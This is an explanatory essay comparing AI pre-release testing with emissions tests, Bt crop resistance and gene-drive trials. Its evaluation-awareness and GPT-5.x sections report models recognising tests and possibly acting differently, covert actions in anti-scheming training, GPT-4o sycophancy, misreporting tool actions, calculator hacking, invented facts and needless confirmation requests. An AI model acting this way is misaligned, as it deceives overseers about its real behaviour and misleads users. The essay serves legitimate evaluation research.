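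OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

Exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the errors can partly cancel. Suppose a model can write correct code for 400 of the 500 problems without help from memory. Faulty tests reject 60 of these solutions, and the model passes 40 other problems only because it remembers the fixes. It scores 76%, close to its true 80%. But an equally able model with no exposure scores 68%, so a buyer would see an eight-point difference between them.

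The errors interact, because exposure helps most where the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 problems add 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure. The examples support this, although the audit doesn't estimate what the models would have scored without exposure.

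OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same method found fewer and milder cases of exposure there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Scores on its 731 public tasks have since become hard to interpret too. OpenAI, which has now audited this benchmark as well, reports that they rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models, tuning and exposure could each produce such a rise. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by writing new problems and keeping them private, but they have to keep writing more as old ones leak or become too easy.

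### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A car tuned for low fuel consumption in the laboratory runs the same way on the road, but the tuning helps less there. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, had software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving the software weakened the controls, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm the lungs.

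In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on American roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Regulators had approved both models based on laboratory tests. The third car, from a different manufacturer, stayed within the limit on most routes, so the roads and instruments could not explain the other two cars' excess emissions.

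US regulators then ran their own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), several carmakers, not only Volkswagen, used software to cheat. More of the usual laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem, because the software would have recognised them.

### How well AI models can tell a test from real use

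Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model may be able to tell a test from real use without saying so, and may say so without acting any differently. Researchers separately measure whether a model can recognise a test, whether it says so, and whether it changes its behaviour.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own earlier work and asked it to classify each as a test or as ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The traditional tests included public and private tests of skills and misbehaviour.

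In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Because the model was asked directly, the rates show its ability to recognise a test but not how often it considers the question while working.

Smaller models are much less accurate. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models that anyone can download. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. People had scored 0.819 in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, and a tenfold increase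 in size raised it by about 0.07.

Part of this apparent awareness was only sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622 on these prompts, and one version of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. A model that reacts to multiple-choice formatting may not recognise that it is being tested, although the formatting could still affect its answers.

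### How often models say so

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for remarks about being in a test. Williams and colleagues found explicit remarks in 1.2% of GPT-5.2's responses in one group of tests for misbehaviour and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Reasoning about how someone would monitor or grade the work, which they call metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76% of responses in those tests and 0.12% in real conversations.

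In tests of skill, the model never explicitly said it was being tested, although it could identify nearly all the transcripts as tests. Developers therefore can't treat a lack of such remarks as evidence that a model is unable to recognise a test.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring the internal activity of six open models as they processed benchmark questions and real users' requests. A simple statistical measure of that activity separated the two kinds of prompt better than chance in all six models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark questions showed no sign that it was aware of being tested. The researchers also could not predict from the internal signal which questions would lead a model to remark on being tested, since the rank correlation between the signal and such remarks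 was below 0.19 in magnitude.

The rate also depends on how much of a model's reasoning a researcher can see, and some developers show outsiders only a summary. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness in 5.1% of the full reasoning texts and 2.6% of the summaries. A tester with only the summaries would have missed about half of the cases.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

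Recognition distorts a test only if the model acts on it. Let q be the share of test cases that a model takes for tests, and k the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and m₀ its rate otherwise. If the conversations are alike in other respects,

rate in tests − rate in real use = (q − k)·(m₁ − m₀)

If the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it thinks it is in a test (m₁ = m₀), the test can be accurate even if the model recognises it every time. Suppose instead that the model recognises 99% of tests (q = 0.99), mistakes 5.4% of real use for a test (k = 0.054), and misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 2% otherwise. The developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 1.01%, but users experience 1.95%. GPT-5.2's detection rates probably overstate q, because nobody asks a model during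 an ordinary test whether it is in one.

There are good reasons why m₁ and m₀ might be equal. A careful driver may drive the same way with an examiner in the car, and there is no obvious reason why a model would solve a mathematics problem differently because it comes from a benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) argues that the effect is small, and Heidari and colleagues say that their results do not establish that models adapt strategically.

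Other studies did find an effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. This correlation does not establish that awareness causes refusal, because a crude and obviously harmful prompt may provoke both the remark and the refusal. Experiments that change the model's awareness while keeping the prompt the same are more convincing. The paper cites one by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who altered internal signals associated with awareness and found that the models' compliance with harmful requests changed.

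*Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The training made covert actions much rarer, but the models' reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement depended on the models recognising the tests.

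Developers have taken the problem seriously enough to discuss evaluation awareness in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. Heidari and colleagues cite examples from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic reported that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model had remarked on being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. This is evidence that a test can become uninformative, but not that the model behaved worse outside the test.

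Experiments that tell a model what situation it is in have given mixed results. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unaltered requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Compliance fell under both framings, so these averages don't support the idea that the models behave well only when they think they are being tested.

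Individual models sometimes reacted much more strongly. One mid-sized model's compliance rose by 30 percentage points when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. However, only 21 of the 140 comparisons between a framing and the unaltered request were statistically significant. That count came from scoring by an AI judge that read the answers, whereas scoring by a simple keyword search produced only one significant effect.

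A model's behaviour may also depend on what kind of test it thinks it is in. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that researchers should report the different kinds of awareness separately because they affect behaviour differently. In particular, a model is more likely to comply with a harmful request if it treats the request as a test of its capabilities. The model could then look less safe in testing than it would be with users, and averaging over all kinds of awareness could hide errors in both directions.

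### How far the comparison with Volkswagen goes

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to pass a test the cars would otherwise have failed, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Heidari and colleagues examined successive versions of the Olmo models, whose developers publish the intermediate stages of training. The internal distinction between benchmark questions and real requests was already present in the base models, which had learned mainly to predict text. During the first stage of training on example answers, the distinction became clearer, and the share of answers showing any awareness of being tested rose from below 1% to between 3% and 4%.

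A base model can learn to recognise tests even though it has no regulatory limit to evade. Benchmark questions differ from users' messages in style and content, and a system that learns to predict text can learn this difference. Developers could also accidentally train a model to behave differently in tests. If they reward good conduct mainly in exercises that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well there but not in general. This would resemble the slow growth of the fuel gap more than Volkswagen's fraud, since the training would improve whatever the developers measured.

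Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but the size of the error does not depend on it. A developer who did not mean to deceive anyone can still publish a misbehaviour rate that is half the true one.

This problem is in one respect harder to fix in AI models. Volkswagen's software had an identifiable function that engineers could remove. In the models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the internal signal was only weakly related to the models' output, so training a model to stop mentioning tests might leave its ability to recognise them intact while depriving testers of a useful warning.

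The lesson about detection applies more directly to AI. The West Virginia researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing outside the laboratory. AI developers can similarly apply their test scoring to real conversations after release, or replay past conversations before release. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.2, all three of their measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

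## Changes that begin after release

Tests sample the conditions that exist before release, but the release itself can change them. A crop that kills its pests favors the few insects that can survive on it. People who get access to a useful AI model find new uses for it, and some look for ways to misuse it. The resulting failures may not appear in any earlier trial, because they depend on how widely and for how long the product is used.

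### How refuges slow resistance

*Bt* maize and cotton make protein toxins that kill certain caterpillars and beetle larvae. In the simplest case, an insect's resistance to a toxin depends on one gene with two variants, or alleles: r, which gives resistance, and s, which does not. Each insect has two copies of the gene. If resistance is recessive, only insects with two r copies (rr) survive on the crop.

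*Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance* cites studies of two moth species in which between 0.01% and 0.1% of the alleles gave resistance before farmers planted *Bt* crops. At 0.1%, with random mating, one insect in a million has two resistance alleles and about one in 500 has one. A laboratory that fed the crop to 1,000 wild insects would have a 0.1% chance of including one with the two resistance alleles needed to survive.

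If the pest had nothing else to eat, the rr insects would be the only survivors, and all their offspring would be resistant. Farmers can prevent this by growing refuges, areas of host plants without the toxin. The many ss insects from the refuges mate with the rare rr survivors, and their rs offspring die on the crop. Entomologists call this the high-dose refuge strategy, because the plants need enough toxin to kill rs insects as well as ss ones.

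Let q be the frequency of r, and f the share of eggs that the pest lays in refuges. If resistance is fully recessive and r is rare,

frequency in the next generation ≈ q + q²·(1 − f)/f

With q at 0.1% and a 4% refuge, the frequency rises only to 0.1024% in one generation. The growth then accelerates, and after 48 generations more than half of the insects are rr. With a 20% refuge, this takes about 260 generations. For a pest with five generations a year, that is about 10 years with the 4% refuge and 52 years with the 20% refuge.

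The calculation changes greatly if some rs insects survive on the crop. Let h be the share that do. While r is rare, its frequency grows each generation by a factor of about

1 + h·(1 − f)/f

| Share of rs insects surviving on the crop (h) | 4% refuge | 20% refuge | 70% refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 13 | 3 | 1.2 |

Tabashnik and Carriere (2017) count a crop as high-dose if h is below 5%. Even when h is 5%, the frequency of the resistance allele more than doubles each generation with a 4% refuge. A crop with a lower dose needs a much larger refuge.

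The same formula shows why a small release would not reveal the problem. If *Bt* plants make up 1% of a pest's food and h is 50%, the allele becomes only 0.5% more common per generation, but if they make up 96%, it becomes 13 times as common. The model leaves out some helpful effects. For example, resistant insects often do worse than others on ordinary plants, in which case refuges select against resistance.

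### Where the resistance predictions held

Researchers call resistance "practical" when more than half of the insects in a population are resistant and the crop works less well in the field. They count one case for each combination of pest species, toxin and country. The total rose from 3 in 2005 to 16 in 2016 and 26 in 2020. The latest count, in *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026), is at least 35 cases involving 11 species in eight countries.

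These counts exclude the successes. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) covers 73 combinations that researchers had monitored by 2020. In 30 of them the pest had not become less susceptible. In another 17 it had, but there was no evidence that the crop was failing in the field. The area planted with *Bt* crops also grew greatly. Tabashnik and Carriere calculate that the number of new cases per 10 million hectares planted in an average year was similar in the first and second decades, at 2.3 and 2.0. The true number of cases is probably higher than any count, because researchers published the evidence an average of 3.4 years after collecting the insects.

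Early models poorly predicted when insects would become resistant to Bt crops. Tabashnik (2025), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, recalls that experts in 1997 predicted resistance in as few as three years. In the 16 cases of resistance known by 2016, it took 0 to 10 years to appear, with an average of 5.2. In 17 other cases, researchers had found no loss of susceptibility after an average of 10.6 years.

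The theory was much better at predicting which crops would last. Tabashnik and Carriere could check the dose in 30 cases. The crop met the high-dose standard in 9 of the 13 cases without any loss of susceptibility, and in none of the 17 with practical resistance or an early warning of it.

The prediction about refuges held too, most clearly for pink bollworm, a caterpillar that attacks cotton. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* reports that non-*Bt* cotton made up more than 25% of Arizona's cotton crop each year from 1996 to 2005. The insect stayed susceptible there. A programme then released 11.4 billion sterile moths over the state, and in 2018 the US government declared the pest eradicated. In India, where refuges were scarce, pink bollworm became resistant to both of the toxins in *Bt* cotton within ten years. *Sustainable agriculture and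 GM crops* describes massive yield losses from the pest among farmers in the Ballari district.

Chinese farmers created refuges by accident when millions of them planted second-generation seed from crosses between *Bt* and ordinary cotton, which left a quarter of the plants in their fields without the toxin. Resistance had been rising, but it then fell. The three countries differ in many other ways, but those differences do not as easily explain a change within one country.

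Australia and the United States provide a similar contrast for two closely related bollworms. The toxin dose in early *Bt* cotton was too low for either. Australia therefore required a refuge of at least 70%, and its bollworm was still susceptible after 19 years. The US minimum was 4%, and researchers found resistance after six years. Both bollworms also feed on other plants, which act as extra refuges, so resistance would spread more slowly than in the table above.

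Resistance to one toxin can also make another less effective before farmers have used it. Some populations of western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots, resisted one *Bt* toxin before any company sold a crop containing it, because they had already adapted to a similar one. Companies have since combined *Bt* toxins with RNA interference, which silences a gene the rootworm needs to live. Seed World's *Field Data Show Rootworm Resistance Erodes Bt + RNAi Protection* (2025) reports that existing resistance has already eroded the protection from this combination. Tabashnik and Carriere had warned in 2017 that this protection might not last without larger refuges.

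Contained tests can show that a pest is able to adapt. *Broad-spectrum resistance to Bacillus thuringiensis toxins by western corn rootworm* reports that rootworms became resistant after three to seven generations of laboratory selection, and in fields planted with the same *Bt* maize for three to seven years. Rootworms have one generation a year, so the laboratory and field results agree closely. Some of this agreement is hindsight, though. Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues (2011) reported resistance on farms in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* before Meihls, Higdon and colleagues (2012) reported in *Greenhouse-Selected Resistance to Cry3Bb1-Producing Corn in Three Western Corn Rootworm Populations* that three generations of greenhouse selection significantly raised survival.

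### Gene transfer at Jacobina

A released insect can change the wild population it mates with. If the lethal gene in OX513A mosquitoes killed all their offspring, releases would shrink a population without altering its genetic make-up. But in the laboratory, 3–4% of the offspring survived to adulthood. The survivors were weak, and nobody knew whether they could breed.

Even this low survival rate could produce many hybrids. If engineered males get half of the matings, 3.5% of their offspring survive, and all other offspring survive, hybrids make up 3.4% of the next generation (0.0175/0.5175). Unless all the hybrids are sterile, some of the released strain's genes will enter the wild population.

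Evans, Kotsakiozi and colleagues (2019), in *Transgenic Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Transfer Genes into a Natural Population*, looked for such genes in Jacobina, a Brazilian city of about 75,000 people surrounded by dry land where the mosquito cannot breed. A programme had released about 450,000 OX513A males there each week for 27 months. The researchers compared more than 21,000 genetic markers across the released strain, local mosquitoes from before the releases, and 347 larvae collected 6, 12 and 27–30 months after the releases began. They chose larvae that did not glow, and so lacked the inserted genes, to see whether the rest of the strain's genome had spread.

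Genes from the released strain, OX513A, had entered the local mosquito population. Before the releases, no local mosquito appeared to have more than 2% of its genome from OX513A. After a year, 45% to 60% of the larvae in the three release areas exceeded that level, and in the last sample 19% to 24% did. Evans and colleagues summarise the share with some OX513A genome as about 10% to 60%, depending on the sample and the cut-off. The amount in each insect was small, averaging about 3% of the genome after a year, with a maximum of 13%.

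Evans and colleagues wrote that mixing the strain, which had Cuban and Mexican ancestors, with Brazilian mosquitoes had "very likely" produced a more robust population through hybrid vigour. The *Scientific Reports* editors objected in an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2020) that the article contained no data to support this. They added that the researchers had taken no samples more than a few weeks after the releases ended, so the article could not show whether the genes persisted. They also criticised it for omitting earlier work by some of the same researchers, which had found that the inserted gene disappears over time. Six of the ten authors agreed with the editors and four disagreed, including the corresponding author, Jeffrey Powell. According to the campaign site GMWatch, the journal refused to publish his reply.

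Oxitec replied that it had reported for years that 3–5% of the offspring survive, that the lethal gene died out soon after the releases stopped, and that the other genes also declined. The company has a commercial interest, but the fall between the second and third samples is consistent with its claim of a decline. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the hybrids might be at a disadvantage. They also found no significant difference in infection between OX513A and local females in a laboratory test with one strain each of dengue and Zika virus.

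The evidence for gene transfer is therefore strong, but no direct evidence supports the claim of a hardier population. The laboratory estimate of survival was not obviously wrong, but it did not include a test of whether the survivors could reproduce outdoors.

Wild female mosquitoes at Jacobina may also have begun to avoid OX513A males, which would resemble pests' resistance to a *Bt* crop. Evans and colleagues mention speculation that this happened, and report that the population returned almost to its original size after about 18 months, while releases were continuing. Oxitec disputes this account, stating that suppression lasted for some weeks beyond the last release and that nobody has observed selective mating in releases of close to a billion males. Comparing local females' mating choices early and late in the programme would have helped to settle the question.

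### Gene drives without a field test

OX513A's lethal gene tends to disappear when releases stop, whereas a self-sustaining gene drive should keep spreading. Naegeli, Bresson and colleagues (2020), in *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, reported that nobody had yet tested an insect with an engineered gene drive in the open, or even in a small confined field trial. No release appears to have followed by late 2026, though this is based on a lack of reports rather than a formal survey. Cage results for gene drives therefore seem never to have been checked in the field, and how well they predict performance there is unknown.

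Cage tests are also poor at detecting resistance. A gene drive that kills or sterilises mosquitoes favours any insect with a mutation that blocks it. Suppose one gene copy in a million has such a mutation. A cage of 600 mosquitoes holds 1,200 copies and has about a 0.1% chance of containing the mutation, while a wild population of 10 million would contain about 20 copies of it. Researchers can select for resistance in larger cages or calculate how fast it would spread, but they can't check their results against a released drive because there hasn't been one.

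### How the use of AI models changes

An AI model's surroundings can change after release even if its weights do not, partly because users find new tasks for it. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 short questions and 1 in 100 long, unattended jobs. If long jobs make up 1% of requests at release, the model fails about 2 times in 10,000 requests. If people come to trust it and long jobs grow to 20% of requests, it fails about 21 times in 10,000, even though the failure rate for each kind of request has not changed.

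Trust can also make users less careful. If a model is right half the time and its users go from catching 60% of its errors to catching 20%, their success rate falls from 80% to 60%.

Giving a model new tools can make its mistakes more serious. A model that can only write text gives a wrong answer when it misreads an invoice, but one connected to a bank account can pay the wrong person. Product updates can have similar effects, but the developer can repeat its tests before releasing them, whereas a customer who connects a tool may not test the combination at all.

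Memory also invalidates the assumption in many tests that each conversation starts from the same state. If a model stores notes about a user, a mistake or a hidden malicious instruction in one conversation can affect later ones. Testing each conversation separately would miss this, so testers need long sequences of conversations in which earlier notes remain available.

Deliberate misuse of AI models is the closest parallel to pest resistance, since people keep the methods that work and drop those that fail. These methods can spread faster than resistance, because one person can publish a successful prompt for everyone to copy, while a resistant insect has to mate and a refuge dilutes its genes. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a test of 10,000 will probably find none. Once someone posts that prompt, others can reuse it, so its rarity no longer limits how often the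 safeguards fail. However, a developer may be able to block a known prompt within days, while plant breeders need years to replace a toxin.

The numbers in these examples are invented to show how the changes would work. Real effects are harder to measure because several things change at once. In METR's trials, for example, the estimated effect of AI on experienced software developers changed from a slowdown to a speed-up during 2025, but better tools, more practice and the developers' choice of tasks could all have contributed. As AI spreads, developers willing to work without it for comparison also become harder to find. AI developers who check their forecasts against real conversations can measure how misbehaviour varies within a deployment, but this alone does not identify the cause.

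### Models that learn in use

Changes would be harder to track if the weights themselves changed during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes this argument with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malicious software. Over the next six months, it might learn about new attacks from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might also learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. The original evaluation would then no longer describe the model in use.

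The essay distinguishes learning that changes a model's weights from memory that the model looks up. An operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so further learning could overwrite it. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

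The essay argues about a possible design and gives no measurements of how fast such a model would drift. It acknowledges that continual learning at scale has not reached the most advanced models and may be some way off. It also treats an evaluation of a fixed model as valid until the next update, which is too generous because a change in how people use the model can raise its overall failure rate tenfold, as in the example above. A developer that keeps earlier weights could return to the version it tested, which is impossible with a population of insects.

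If developers do adopt such systems, the essay suggests re-evaluating a model once it drifts past a set limit, logging what it learns, and keeping the parts that control safety separate from the parts that keep learning. None of these methods is fully developed. The first resembles resistance monitoring, in which a measured change is meant to trigger action before the crop fails.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

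Limited release is good at exposing failures that even a small number of users would encounter, but less good at exposing those that depend on scale. A few hectares of *Bt* cotton put little pressure on pests to evolve resistance, and a model available to a few trusted customers attracts few attackers. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring as they expand access.

Monitoring can also be falsely reassuring while the failure is still rare. Suppose r has reached a frequency of 1% in the model of recessive resistance. Only one insect in 10,000 is then rr, so a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Yet with a 4% refuge, more than half of the insects will be resistant within eight generations. Researchers can find the allele earlier with an F₂ screen, in which they breed wild insects for two generations so that some grandchildren inherit two copies of a hidden r allele. Tabashnik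 and Carriere cite an Australian screen that estimated the frequency of alleles for resistance to a newer toxin, Vip3Aa, at 3.4% in one bollworm species before any farmer had planted a crop containing the toxin.

Monitors can combine such screens with field observations. In *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer*, Canadian researchers grew small plots of *Bt* maize to look for damage and tested local insects in the laboratory. They found that resistance was increasing in eastern Canada. Such results are useful only if farmers and seed companies then change what they plant.

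The company that hosts an AI model can often monitor it much faster, because the conversations pass through its computers, although privacy rules and contracts may limit what its staff can read. If the company finds a serious fault, it can restrict a tool, restore an earlier version or switch the model off. If the company has published the weights for anyone to download, it can't see how people use their copies or force them to install a correction.

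| Released product | What the developer can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| *Bt* crop | Stop selling the seed | Resistant insects, escaped plants |
| OX513A mosquitoes | Stop releasing males | Some of the strain's other genes |
| Self-sustaining gene drive | No current method of recall | The drive itself |
| Hosted AI model | Withdraw access | Harm already done, text and code already produced |
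| Downloadable AI model | Stop distributing the weights | Every copy already downloaded |

Even when a system can be withdrawn, withdrawal is sometimes only partly effective. Resistance to a *Bt* toxin may decline once farmers plant more refuges, as in China, but some resistance alleles remain. A developer that switches off a hosted model may also harm customers who have built their work around it.

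Developers can reduce the risk by taking a reversible step first. Naegeli and colleagues suggest field-testing a related self-limiting strain before a self-sustaining drive. An AI developer can similarly host a model for some months before deciding whether to publish its weights. Neither trial covers all of the later risk, because a self-limiting strain does not spread as a drive does, and users of a hosted model cannot retrain it to remove its safeguards.

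## Forecasting an AI model's misbehaviour before release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release, including on real users, and judged it an improvement.

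### Why the tests missed GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI trains such updates partly by scoring the model's answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

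| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skill, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None |

The safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured it. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing either, as some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

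The user trial was the most realistic of these checks, because people used the model for their own purposes. But it recorded ratings, preferences and usage, which are proxies for whether a model is good for people, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning such ratings. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers' impressions. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases it would delay by always acting on such doubts.

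The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was faster than withdrawing a crop, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure could affect many of them. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release, and offer some updates to volunteers first.

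The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The reasons it gives are that many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are meant to, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour with real users, and testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. In one study it cites, models tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

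The report covers evidence published before December 2025. Since then, OpenAI has forecast how often some kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, then counted the actual cases to measure the gap.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. Keep each one up to a randomly chosen message from the user and delete everything after it.
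2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any that matter to the list of behaviours to count.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, an AI model that labels each reply, and count how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

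The sample represents ordinary use, unlike OpenAI's standard safety tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI warns in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that error rates on such prompts do not represent average use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 29.4% of the difficult prompts about harassment, but graders found harassment in 70.4 of every 100,000 real replies, a rate about 400 times lower. Real conversations also give a model few clues that it is being tested.

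Difficult prompts can also cause false alarms. When GPT-5.5 scored poorly on hateful content, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task.

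The researchers forecast rates of misbehaviour for the last three releases, each from conversations with the previous model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the results, which covered the second and third weeks after release. Two weeks is too short to test for changes that develop over months, such as users becoming less careful.

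### Rises and falls

Williams and colleagues compared how well their simulation and the difficult prompts predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The comparison covers only the nine kinds of harmful content for which OpenAI has difficult prompts. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases where the rate changed this much.

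The simulation did better than the difficult prompts, but its advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest. In three of the 13 cases, all concerning extremist content, no model had given an unsafe answer to any of the difficult prompts. The difficult prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as an error. Without these cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The 13 cases also cover only rates that changed substantially, and a developer does not know before release which rates those will be. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

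The simulation could get the direction of change right even when its rates were wrong, because it also replayed conversations with the old model. For harassment, it estimated rates of 34.2 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 and 29.2 for GPT-5.2, when the real rates were 70.4 and 56.0. Both estimates were about half the real rates, but the simulation correctly predicted a decrease.

### How often each behaviour occurs

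Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median ratio error of 1.5 over the three releases, with some errors about ten times larger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue.

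| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Ratio error of forecast | Ratio error if no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
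| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The forecast for tool misreporting was a clear success. The rate more than tripled, and a developer relying on the previous model's record would have had no warning. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. The forecast implied that this would become much rarer than with GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common.

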